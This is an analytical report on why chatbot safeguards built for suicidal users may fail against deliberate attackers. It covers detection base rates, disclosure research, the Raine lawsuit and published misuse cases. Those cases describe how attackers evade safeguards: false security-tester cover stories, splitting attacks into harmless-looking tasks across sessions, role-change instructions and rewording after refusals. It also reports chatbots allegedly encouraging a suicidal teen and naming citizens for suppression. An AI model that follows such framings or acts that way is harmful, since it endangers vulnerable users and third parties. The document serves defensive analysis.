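# Why safeguards for vulnerable users may fail against deliberate attackers

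## Whom are safeguards for vulnerable users built to protect, and how do they work?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have safeguards for people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Software looks for signs of distress in what a person writes. When it finds them, the chatbot withholds dangerous details, answers with more care and points the person towards help. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) announced the addition of short notes about a person's earlier conversations, so that a warning sign from one day can change an answer on another.

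AI companies also have to deal with people who want to use a chatbot to hurt others, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. In the same announcement, OpenAI raised the possibility of using similar methods against these dangers. Those methods could help because an attacker's purpose, like a suicidal person's, may become clear only over several conversations. But OpenAI developed them for people it wanted to help, and an attacker wants the safeguard to fail. Whether the methods work against attackers depends on what their designers assumed about the user.

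### Two models of the user

Safeguards against suicide rest on a *user-as-victim model*, in which the person the safeguard looks for is also the person who would be harmed. Suppose a student tells ChatGPT that she no longer sees a reason to live, and two days later asks how many tablets of a common painkiller would be dangerous. If the safeguard works, she benefits. Shame or fear of who will find out may keep her from disclosing what she feels, but she has no project that detection would ruin.

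The *user-as-adversary model* assumes a user who wants to harm others and will try to defeat the safeguard. For example, a man who plans to break into a hospital's network asks for help with a flaw in its login software and claims that the hospital hired him to test it. He is not in danger himself, and he will lose the system's help if it recognises his plan, so he has a motive to reword the request, leave out the target or return under another name.

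Harm to others falls between the two. A man who has lost his job, talks about suicide and then asks when his former manager leaves the office may be both distressed and dangerous. He may confide in a chatbot for the same reasons as the student, hide his plans like the intruder, or do both in one evening.

OpenAI's treatment of such users borrows from both models. Its work on context covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and in all three it trains ChatGPT to calm the situation and guide the user towards support. Outside the chat, OpenAI treated these cases differently. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that it sent conversations about plans to hurt other people to a small team that could ban accounts and, if a threat was imminent, involve the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy.

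OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the stricter route in more detail. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained reviewers then assess it in context, including any pattern in the person's behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough breach, OpenAI revokes access, subject to appeal. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones, which would make little sense if it regarded them only as a victim. OpenAI keeps its criteria for involving the police flexible because a user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

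In late October 2026 OpenAI announced further measures for this middle group. When someone's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will become more guarded with information the person could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), a summary of the company's post. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Another measure gives everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, so it doesn't depend on a guess about the user.

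### One conversation, step by step

On Monday, the system has to detect the warning sign in the student's messages. The model that writes the answers does part of this work, because OpenAI trains it with detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how a good answer differs from a bad one. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as self-harm, run alongside the model. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped with this research by writing ideal answers and rating the chatbot's. Their ratings of the same responses agreed between 71% and 77% of the time, so the standard against which OpenAI measures the chatbot is slightly imprecise.

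Safeguards also depend on the model taking account of a warning sign after it first appears. Within a single conversation, the model can use earlier messages, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might give a helpline number when a user first mentions suicide, then give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. By October, the company estimated reliability at over 95% on a set of difficult long conversations. When the user starts a new conversation, the earlier warning sign may be missing altogether. OpenAI was already researching ways to carry such signs over, and the notes it announced in May 2026 are meant to do this.

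The answer changes on Wednesday. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm and respond with supportive language instead. A newer method, which it calls safe completion, trains the model to leave out the unsafe part of an answer and still help where it can. The model might tell the student that a painkiller overdose needs urgent treatment even if she feels well, without giving a number of tablets. If the model still produces an answer that breaks the rules, a classifier can block it, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) also describes a router that handed a conversation to another model in real time when it showed signs of acute distress.

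Along with changing its answer, ChatGPT directs people in the United States to the 988 crisis line and people in Britain to the Samaritans. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend or relative as a contact in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out to the contact directly. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, within an hour if possible. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice that self-harm came up, without a transcript. The user can remove the contact at any time.

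The system notifies users when it has detected something and lets them switch off part of its response. This openness suits people OpenAI is trying to help, but it would also be useful to an intruder who wanted to learn which requests trigger detection.

These steps can fail even when a user hides nothing. The tiny group of people who read the worst ChatGPT conversations cannot keep up with the volume, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account, but received no alerts.

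### Safety summaries

OpenAI calls its notes on earlier conversations *safety summaries*. They are short, factual records of safety-related context that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. A model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning writes them. The student's summary might record that she had expressed suicidal thoughts two days before. Her question about tablets could otherwise come from a nurse, or from a parent who has just found a toddler with an open packet, but the summary gives the model reason to consider that she may be at risk.

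The summaries are narrow in scope, OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, and the model uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the features that let ChatGPT remember a user's tastes or projects. OpenAI did not publish an example or say how long it keeps the summaries.

Mental health professionals from OpenAI's Global Physicians Network, a panel of outside clinicians, advised on the design. They included psychiatrists and psychologists with expertise in suicide prevention, self-harm and forensic psychology, which applies psychology to crime and the law. They helped decide when the system should create a summary, how much of the past is relevant and how long the model should take it into account. These are clinical questions about how long a crisis lasts and what a warning sign looks like. OpenAI did not claim to have considered the separate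 question of how long an attacker might wait between two requests.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations that simulated high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The tests that spanned several conversations used GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
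|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

These percentages are hard to use because OpenAI gave no baselines. If they are relative increases, a 50% gain could take a model from 20 safe answers in 100 to 30, or from 60 to 90, so a reader cannot tell whether the improved model still fails most of the time or only occasionally. The figures also don't show which kind of harm the model handles better. The 16% gain may be small because the model had little room to improve. For example, a rise from 80 safe answers in 100 to 93 is about 16%.

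OpenAI also graded the summaries themselves, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. A factual error may do more damage in a summary than in a single reply, because it can affect later conversations until the summary expires. The summaries seem to have little downside for ordinary users. In OpenAI's internal testing, people had no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without them.

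The more serious limit of these tests, where attackers are concerned, is that OpenAI did not report one with a user who knew that the system kept summaries and tried to keep incriminating facts out of them. The test conversations were difficult because the signs of risk were faint or far apart. Good results on them are evidence that the model can connect scattered signs when they are present, but give little idea of what happens when someone removes those signs.

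Later tests came closer to simulating a user who resists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in September, includes mental health tests with simulated users whom OpenAI describes as realistic yet adversarial. Each conversation develops in response to what the model writes, and the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These conversations test the model's answers harder than a fixed script does, but the score doesn't measure how often a detector would find a person trying to avoid detection.

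### The remark about biology and cyber misuse

The work described in OpenAI's May announcement covered only self-harm and harm to others. In one sentence near the end, OpenAI wrote that in future "we may explore whether similar methods can help" in other areas, such as biology or cyber safety, "with careful safeguards in place". This was an idea for research, and OpenAI set no date for it and did not promise to use safety summaries in their current form.

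Some safeguards now consider more than one conversation at a time, mostly in cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) listed automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would make clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, was more specific about the safeguards for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had improved the ability of its cyber safeguards to "handle cross conversation context". For accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, the model now refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring systems take in more context.

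Like a safety summary, this makes later answers more cautious because of earlier behaviour. However, OpenAI did not present it as an extension of the summaries, and it relies on different evidence. The student's summary depends on what she reveals about her state of mind, while an account can come under closer review for cyber misuse because of what its owner repeatedly tries to do, such as chain exploits together (exploits are methods of using software flaws to break in).

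OpenAI has disclosed less about its use of context in biology. It trained GPT-6 Astra with a stricter boundary that it can switch on in high-risk scenarios, which makes the model decline a wider range of requests that have both peaceful and harmful uses. With the boundary on, the model scored 0.977 out of 1 on OpenAI's own measure of safe answers. The system card does not describe a biological counterpart to the notes on distress. It uses the phrase "safety context" for a safeguard that combines signals across conversations, but in connection with self-harm and violence. That safeguard appears to be the May system or a close descendant.

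The threat model for cyber misuse, which describes whom OpenAI must stop and how they operate, already includes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". OpenAI's engineers therefore distinguish attackers from vulnerable users, but it is still unclear how much a method designed to protect vulnerable users can help stop attackers.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

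*Recall* is the share of target cases that a detector finds. *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct, and an incorrect alarm is a *false alarm*. The *base rate* is how common target cases are among everyone checked.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would find 135 of those 150 people and miss 15. It would also flag about 1,000 people who showed no such indicators, so only 135 of about 1,135 alarms would be correct, a precision of 12%.

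Now let an equally good detector look for something that one user in 10,000 does. The 100,000 users include ten such people. The detector finds nine of them and still raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision drops below 1%. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the rate of false alarms among everyone else, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Precision falls as *b* falls, even if recall is perfect. OpenAI illustrated this with a test for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives (false alarms) to get useful recall.

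How many false alarms a safeguard can tolerate depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm about suicide often means that someone sees a helpline number they did not need. After a false alarm about violence or hacking, a novelist can lose an account or a security engineer can lose a week's work, which is one reason to have a person review the case before imposing the heavier penalties. People planning a biological attack are surely far rarer than one user in 10,000, so an equally accurate detector for them would raise more false alarms for each real case, even if none of them tried to hide.

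Recall is harder to measure than precision. A company can review the cases it flagged and count the mistakes, but it has to estimate how many it missed. OpenAI cautioned that conversations about suicide, psychosis or mania are so rare that small differences in measurement can significantly change its figures.

### Five assumptions

The safeguards for people in distress rest on five assumptions, most of them unstated:

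1. The user discloses the facts a safeguard needs, on purpose or without caring who notices (*cooperative disclosure*).
2. One person keeps one account, so that Monday's warning is still attached to her on Wednesday.
3. The warning sign stays the same after the company deploys a detector for it.
4. The user does not resist the response, whether that is a gentler answer or a message to a friend.
5. Improving the average case is worth doing even if the safeguard misses some cases.

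## Do people in distress tell a chatbot what its safeguards need to know?

People in distress should be the users most likely to tell a chatbot what its safeguards need to know, because detection usually brings them help rather than punishment. Many do tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. But patients who later die by suicide often don't mention such thoughts to their clinicians, and OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many people don't mention them to ChatGPT.

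### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the share had not changed, about 1.35 million of them were showing such signs every week.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure is broader than the first because it includes hints and thoughts without a plan. Someone who writes only that her family would manage better without her might add to the count of messages but not to the count of users.

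OpenAI made these estimates by applying its guides on sensitive conversations to real traffic. It called the analysis initial and warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improved. It did not publish the detector's error rates, which matter a lot when the target is so rare. Suppose the true share is 0.15%, and a detector finds 80% of these users but also flags one in every thousand of the others. The measured share would be 0.22%, and nearly half of the people counted would be false alarms. Without false alarms, the measured share would be 0.12%. OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected for either kind of error.

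Even a perfect detector could count only people who gave a sign in their chats. It would miss a man who is planning suicide but asks ChatGPT only for help with a cover letter. Calculating a disclosure rate from the 0.15% would require knowing how many of that week's users were suicidal, and that number would have to come from a source other than their chats, such as a confidential survey. OpenAI's tests of its models don't provide it either, because they used conversations in which self-harm or suicide had already come up. On more than 1,000 of these difficult conversations, its automated graders judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version.

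### What people tell clinicians

Clinical researchers can find out who later died by suicide and check what those people had said beforehand, which OpenAI can't easily do. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. The pooled recall (called sensitivity in medicine) was 41%, meaning that about 59% of those who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at the earlier assessment.

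Recall was 46% among current and former psychiatric patients, but 22% in other settings such as general practice, the armed forces and prisons. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom are not psychiatric patients. It is a rough guide, though, because results in individual studies ranged from 0% to 97%.

Some of those who died probably had no suicidal thoughts to disclose when a clinician assessed them, so the 59% should not be read as the share of people who lied. Such thoughts can come and go within a short time, and many of the studies followed people for years. Most of the studies were also unclear about how suicidal thoughts were identified. McHugh and colleagues measured how often people had not expressed such thoughts at some earlier point, rather than how often they denied them at their last appointment.

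Studies of people known to have had suicidal thoughts come closer to measuring how many tell no one. The British survey *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* cites a meta-analysis in which only 44% of mental health patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told anyone. In the survey's own sample the figure was 84%, which the researchers suspected was partly because people willing to take part in such a survey are also more willing to confide in others. Patients who had used the internet for suicide-related purposes were more likely to have told someone than those who had not. But the survey also cites two studies in which young people who looked for help online were less likely to tell anyone offline. If the same is true of people who seek help from chatbots, some may disclose their suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT.

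Whether someone discloses depends heavily on who is listening. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* includes 812 people who had told someone about suicidal thoughts. Roughly two-thirds had told a partner, friend or relative and about a third had told a mental health professional, so some had told a person close to them but not a professional. Only ten had told an internet therapy programme.

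A patient can be open with her doctor about almost everything except suicidal thoughts. *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* (Litschi, Lancaster and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 clinicians about veterans and other military clients who did not disclose such thoughts. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on conversation, because a long and intimate exchange may still leave out the one fact the safeguard needs.

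The evidence that shame keeps people from disclosing suicidal thoughts is mixed. In *Non-disclosing youth*, young people who had told a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts tended to have more severe thoughts and a better working relationship with their therapist than those who hadn't. They also reported more personal stigma about suicide, the opposite of what one would expect if shame were the main obstacle. These associations were small, and a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether the stigma came before or after the disclosure.

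Some people who answer "no" to a question about suicidal thoughts are not hiding anything. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* asked 1,570 people whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves, and 332 said no. When asked more specific questions, 46 of those 332 reported having thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. Another 127 reported passive thoughts, such as wishing they did not exist. These people may not have considered their thoughts serious, or may have understood the first question differently from how it was meant.

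This gives a chatbot one advantage over a screening form. It can respond to what users write in their own words, so they don't have to decide whether their thoughts count as suicidal. The disadvantage is that a chatbot usually doesn't raise the subject itself.

### Disclosure to computers

The review *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings* describes a 1989 study by Levine and colleagues in which patients answered questions about suicide and self-harm on a computer. The results suggested that patients would tell the computer things they might not tell a clinician. The computer interview also appeared to predict suicidality better than the clinician's interview did.

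Later research gives a possible reason. *The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* cites a study by Lucas and colleagues in which people shared more personal information with agents run by a machine than with agents run by a human. A machine doesn't look shocked, and its users may worry less about being judged.

According to *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy*, people were more open about mental health symptoms with conversational AI than with a human listener, but more reluctant to disclose other sensitive information, such as binge drinking. A safeguard that has to judge risk from several facts at once may therefore receive some of those facts and not others.

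The 1989 result may not hold for ChatGPT. Levine's patients answered direct questions in a clinical setting, whereas most ChatGPT users come for another purpose and decide for themselves whether to mention suicide. OpenAI's staff may also review serious cases, and users who know this might hold back as they would with a clinician. The research makes it plausible that some people tell a chatbot more than they tell a doctor, but it does not establish what share of suicidal users tell it what its safeguards need to know.

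### The Raine lawsuit

Some users tell a chatbot a lot about their distress and still don't get a safe response. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August. According to Tech Policy Press, their complaint alleges that he told the chatbot about several suicide attempts and shared photographs of injuries, and that it encouraged him and helped him with his plans.

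The complaint also includes figures from OpenAI's moderation systems. According to the family, these systems recorded 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If these numbers are right, the software detected the warning signs repeatedly. Even a rule that ignored everything below 90% confidence would have left 23 flagged messages.

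In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI said that a full reading of Adam's chats showed ChatGPT had not caused his death, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The filing also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reported.

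Both sides therefore describe a user who disclosed the central fact. OpenAI relies on his disclosures in its defence to argue that his difficulties began before he used the product. The two sides dispute how the chatbot responded, what effect this had and who was responsible.

They also disagree about the evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December the family chose to keep only part of them sealed. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that an amended complaint in October added the allegation that OpenAI relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before Adam's death.

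According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, OpenAI blamed misuse of ChatGPT and cited its terms of use, which forbid users to bypass protective measures. If Adam did bypass some of those measures, he resisted the system's response without hiding his state of mind. A user can be entirely open about his distress while seeking an answer the model is trained to withhold, so a safeguard can detect the distress and still fail to protect him.

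The courts have not settled these questions. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The litigation was still being organised in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead it for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

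However, OpenAI acknowledged some relevant weaknesses outside court in August 2025. It said that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and that its system had failed to block some content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was. OpenAI mentioned recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises but didn't name any of them, so its statement can't establish what went wrong in Adam's conversations.

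The more someone confides in a chatbot, the more evidence its safeguards have, but the longer the conversation becomes. A very open user may therefore have ended up in the kind of long exchange where OpenAI's safeguards were weakest. The company's own tests later that year suggest that it reduced this problem.

### Teenagers and age checks

Teenagers are the clearest example of vulnerable users who try to defeat a safeguard. On ChatGPT, a teenager who passes for an adult may lose the stronger protections for minors. OpenAI's announcements include no figures on how often this happens, but British researchers have measured it across websites, apps and games.

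BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got round an age check, and a further 14% had tried and failed. The share who had succeeded rose from 28% among 11- and 12-year-olds to 43% among older children. The children reported their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated it and others concealed it.

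Most of this evasion took little effort. Children most often met checks that only asked them to tick a box or enter a date of birth, and those who had pretended to be older most often gave a false date of birth. Far fewer had used a relative's identity document, altered an image or worn a disguise. Of the children who had got round a check, 60% had also encountered a stricter one, such as an age estimate from a photograph, but they had not necessarily got round that one.

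More than half of the children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no age check or an easy one. So if a company strengthened its own check, fewer children might get past it, but some might move to a service with weaker protection.

Among children who had got round a check, 59% had learned how from friends or others their own age, and a third from online media such as videos and forums. A method that works can spread this way to children who would not have found it alone. Some parents also help. In a survey that Fortune (2026) reported, 17% of parents said they had actively helped a child get round age restrictions, and a further 9% said they had allowed it or knowingly ignored it.

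These children are still potential victims. Those who pretended to be older mostly wanted to use social media, games or chat apps, and about half of all the children who had got round a check said they had then seen harmful content. Many knew the risks. When BMG Research asked what might stop them in future, 44% chose checks that are harder to beat, 40% the fear of a permanent ban and 39% a message to their parents, but 12% said none of the suggested measures would.

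Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, concluded in its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) that no single method or process eliminates the risk of circumvention, and recommended several layers of protection. It also rejected age inference, which estimates a user's age from behaviour, as a way to enforce a minimum age. A service can infer a child's age only after the child has signed up and used it for long enough to leave evidence.

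### Silence and evasion

Vulnerable people reveal some facts and hide others, depending on what they expect to happen if they tell. A 15-year-old may give a false date of birth to open an account and, an hour later, tell the chatbot that she has been hurting herself. She lies about her age because the truth would keep her from getting the account, and she talks about her distress because she hopes for comfort.

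A large number of users send chatbots messages that contain clear signs of suicidal thoughts. A safeguard that relies on disclosure assumes that everyone else who may be at risk will also reveal such thoughts, and the clinical evidence suggests that they often don't. A company can still reasonably build such a safeguard, because it can help each person who does speak even if others stay silent.

Designers can also plan for people who stay silent out of shame or fear. These people usually want to avoid a listener's reaction, and may speak if they trust the listener more or are asked a better question. The 46 people who first answered "no" reported active suicidal thoughts when asked a more specific question. Even people who avoid the subject may reveal their distress in other ways, since they have no particular reason to study the detector or remove every sign it could use.

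Someone making a sustained effort to defeat a detector can try again after a refusal, learn from it what to leave out, and use any trust the system places in him. A more specific question may tell him what the system screens for. Most of the teenagers in the British survey did much less, because a false date of birth was often enough. Their behaviour shows that people evade even safeguards meant to protect them, but it shows little about how far a determined adult would go.

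## Do people planning harm hide their purpose from a chatbot?

Adults who set out to harm others do not always hide their purpose from a chatbot. In the cases that AI companies and police have made public, some people disguised their location but then described their work to the chatbot in detail. Others asked questions that could have had an innocent purpose, or invented a respectable reason for an attack. All of these people were discovered, so their cases are a poor guide to how many others hid successfully.

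### Operators who described their work

People working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude, the AI company Anthropic's chatbot, to plan campaigns at home and abroad. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they signed up with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. But they repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and role. These remarks helped investigators tie each operation to its institution, according to Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic found the accounts through its own investigations and banned them, though some of the content had reached channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

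OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar mix of secrecy and openness in two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Both groups used VPNs, but a user in one group called the social media accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The other group asked ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to build believable fake personas and keep Facebook from noticing the coordination. Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in October 2026 mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

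These operators had a practical reason to be open, because a chatbot can't write a useful progress report unless the user explains the project and how it is going. They probably saw the block on their country as the obstacle and the conversation as ordinary office work. This was cooperative disclosure, even though they didn't want to help OpenAI or Anthropic.

Someone planning to kill may be more careful than someone paid to post comments. But violent people can be careless too. OpenAI detected violent content in the account of the person who later attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and banned the account months before the shooting.

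### The Las Vegas bombing

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded, injuring seven people. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the day before he rented the truck, he asked ChatGPT about the legal limit for buying Tannerite, a brand of exploding rifle target, in Colorado and which pistol could set it off. He also asked about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune (2025).

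A sport shooter planning a New Year trip might ask all of these questions. Others were harder to explain, such as the questions about how to detonate explosives that the AI Incident Database says appeared in slides the police released. But none of the questions quoted in these accounts mentions a hotel, a victim or a wish to die. Livelsberger was a danger to himself as well as to others, yet a safeguard that screens for suicidal talk would have found none in these questions.

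Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that police disclosed the man's use of ChatGPT on 7 January, after investigating his searches. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities (Carrier Management, 2025). The warnings suggest that the model detected some risk, but he was free to ignore them.

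*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the case as an example of a harmful task split into questions that look harmless one by one. The description fits the questions, but these accounts don't establish that Livelsberger worded them to avoid detection. He may have asked only about the few things he didn't know, as people do with a search engine. Either way, ChatGPT lacked the most important information, his purpose.

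### The false security testers

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign whose operators had lied to Claude about their purpose. The company attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. The story was plausible because real testers ask for this kind of help.

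Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the deception worked. Human operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and assigned them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Claude therefore received much accurate technical information about the attack, along with a false account of who was behind it and why.

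Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attack was so sustained and intense. Claude was doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. By its count, the attackers had broken into a handful of their targets.

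The cover story got the attackers past Claude's training for long enough to launch the campaign, but it could not hide the volume of work. A patient attacker with one target would have generated much less activity. The kinds of help the group sought might not have exposed it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic analysis of banned accounts, gave the group the highest possible risk score, yet the group had used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium-risk. It differed from those accounts by chaining the techniques together with little human involvement.

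### How common is concealment?

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some kinds of concealment look more common in it than others. Operators very often hid their location or identity from Anthropic, and in every surveillance case they also tried to get around controls designed to detect misuse. But one surveillance operator told Claude to act as an analyst serving the Chinese government, and another user said outright that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

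In all four cases of weapons development, the users spread their work over many sessions to conceal what they were building. By contrast, in at least four of the nine influence operations, the instructions to Claude made the deception plain. An operator in Kenya asked for posts that would look like spontaneous public comment. The Iranian propagandists asked for manuals on "cognitive warfare". An Iranian opposition network told Claude, in Persian, that it was now a specific living activist and had it chat with his contacts. An operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude a standing document about a covert campaign to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood.

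The difference probably reflects the kind of help these people needed. Claude can write part of a control program without knowing that it will steer a rocket, but it can't imitate a grassroots movement unless someone tells it to. The examples below show how widely operators varied in what they revealed, even within one company's report.

| Operation | What the operators told Claude | What they concealed | What led Anthropic to it |
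|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | The posts should look spontaneous | Who was behind the campaign | A tip from OpenAI |
| Radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | Which pro-Russian points to put in the news | Russian control, from listeners | A tip from outside investigators |
| Invented news in Bangladesh | The stories to fabricate, through a script named "fake_news_3.py" | The scale of the work, by rotating 29 accounts | Its own investigation |
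| Rocket guidance in Yemen | The engineering problems to solve | The goal, and the product the software was for | Its own investigation |
| Anti-torpedo system in China | The weapon's specification | Their affiliation, by posing as a US defence manufacturer | Its own investigation |

A user can also start openly and hide their purpose later. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building spying software, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into smaller pieces. Sellers of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude refused. In China, Claude declined to prepare a report for suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it gave guidance that named ten private citizens as people to control.

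Someone who appears careless in the first message may therefore not stay that way after a refusal.

### The people nobody caught

A threat report can describe only people who were detected. Careless offenders are easier to detect, so they will make up a larger share of those detected than of offenders in general.

Suppose there are 100 careless offenders and 100 careful ones, and a company catches 80 of the careless and five of the careful. Careless people then make up 94% of its cases, although they are only half of all offenders. The company can't correct for this from its own files, because it doesn't know what share of careful offenders it catches. It would report the same 85 cases if there were 500 careful offenders and it caught 1% of them.

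Companies choose which cases to publish, and the ones they choose may involve more concealment than the full set they catch. Anthropic writes that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. An elaborate espionage operation is more likely to qualify than a man who asks for a computer virus, gets a refusal and gives up. But the people caught may hide their purpose less than offenders as a whole, which would bias published cases in the opposite direction. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

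Large datasets have the same problem. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only banned accounts for which the company knew enough about what the user had done, so users who revealed little were less likely to be counted. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also report "defense evasion" in 84.4% of cases, but this figure counts users who sought help hiding from their victims' security systems, not users who hid their purpose from Claude.

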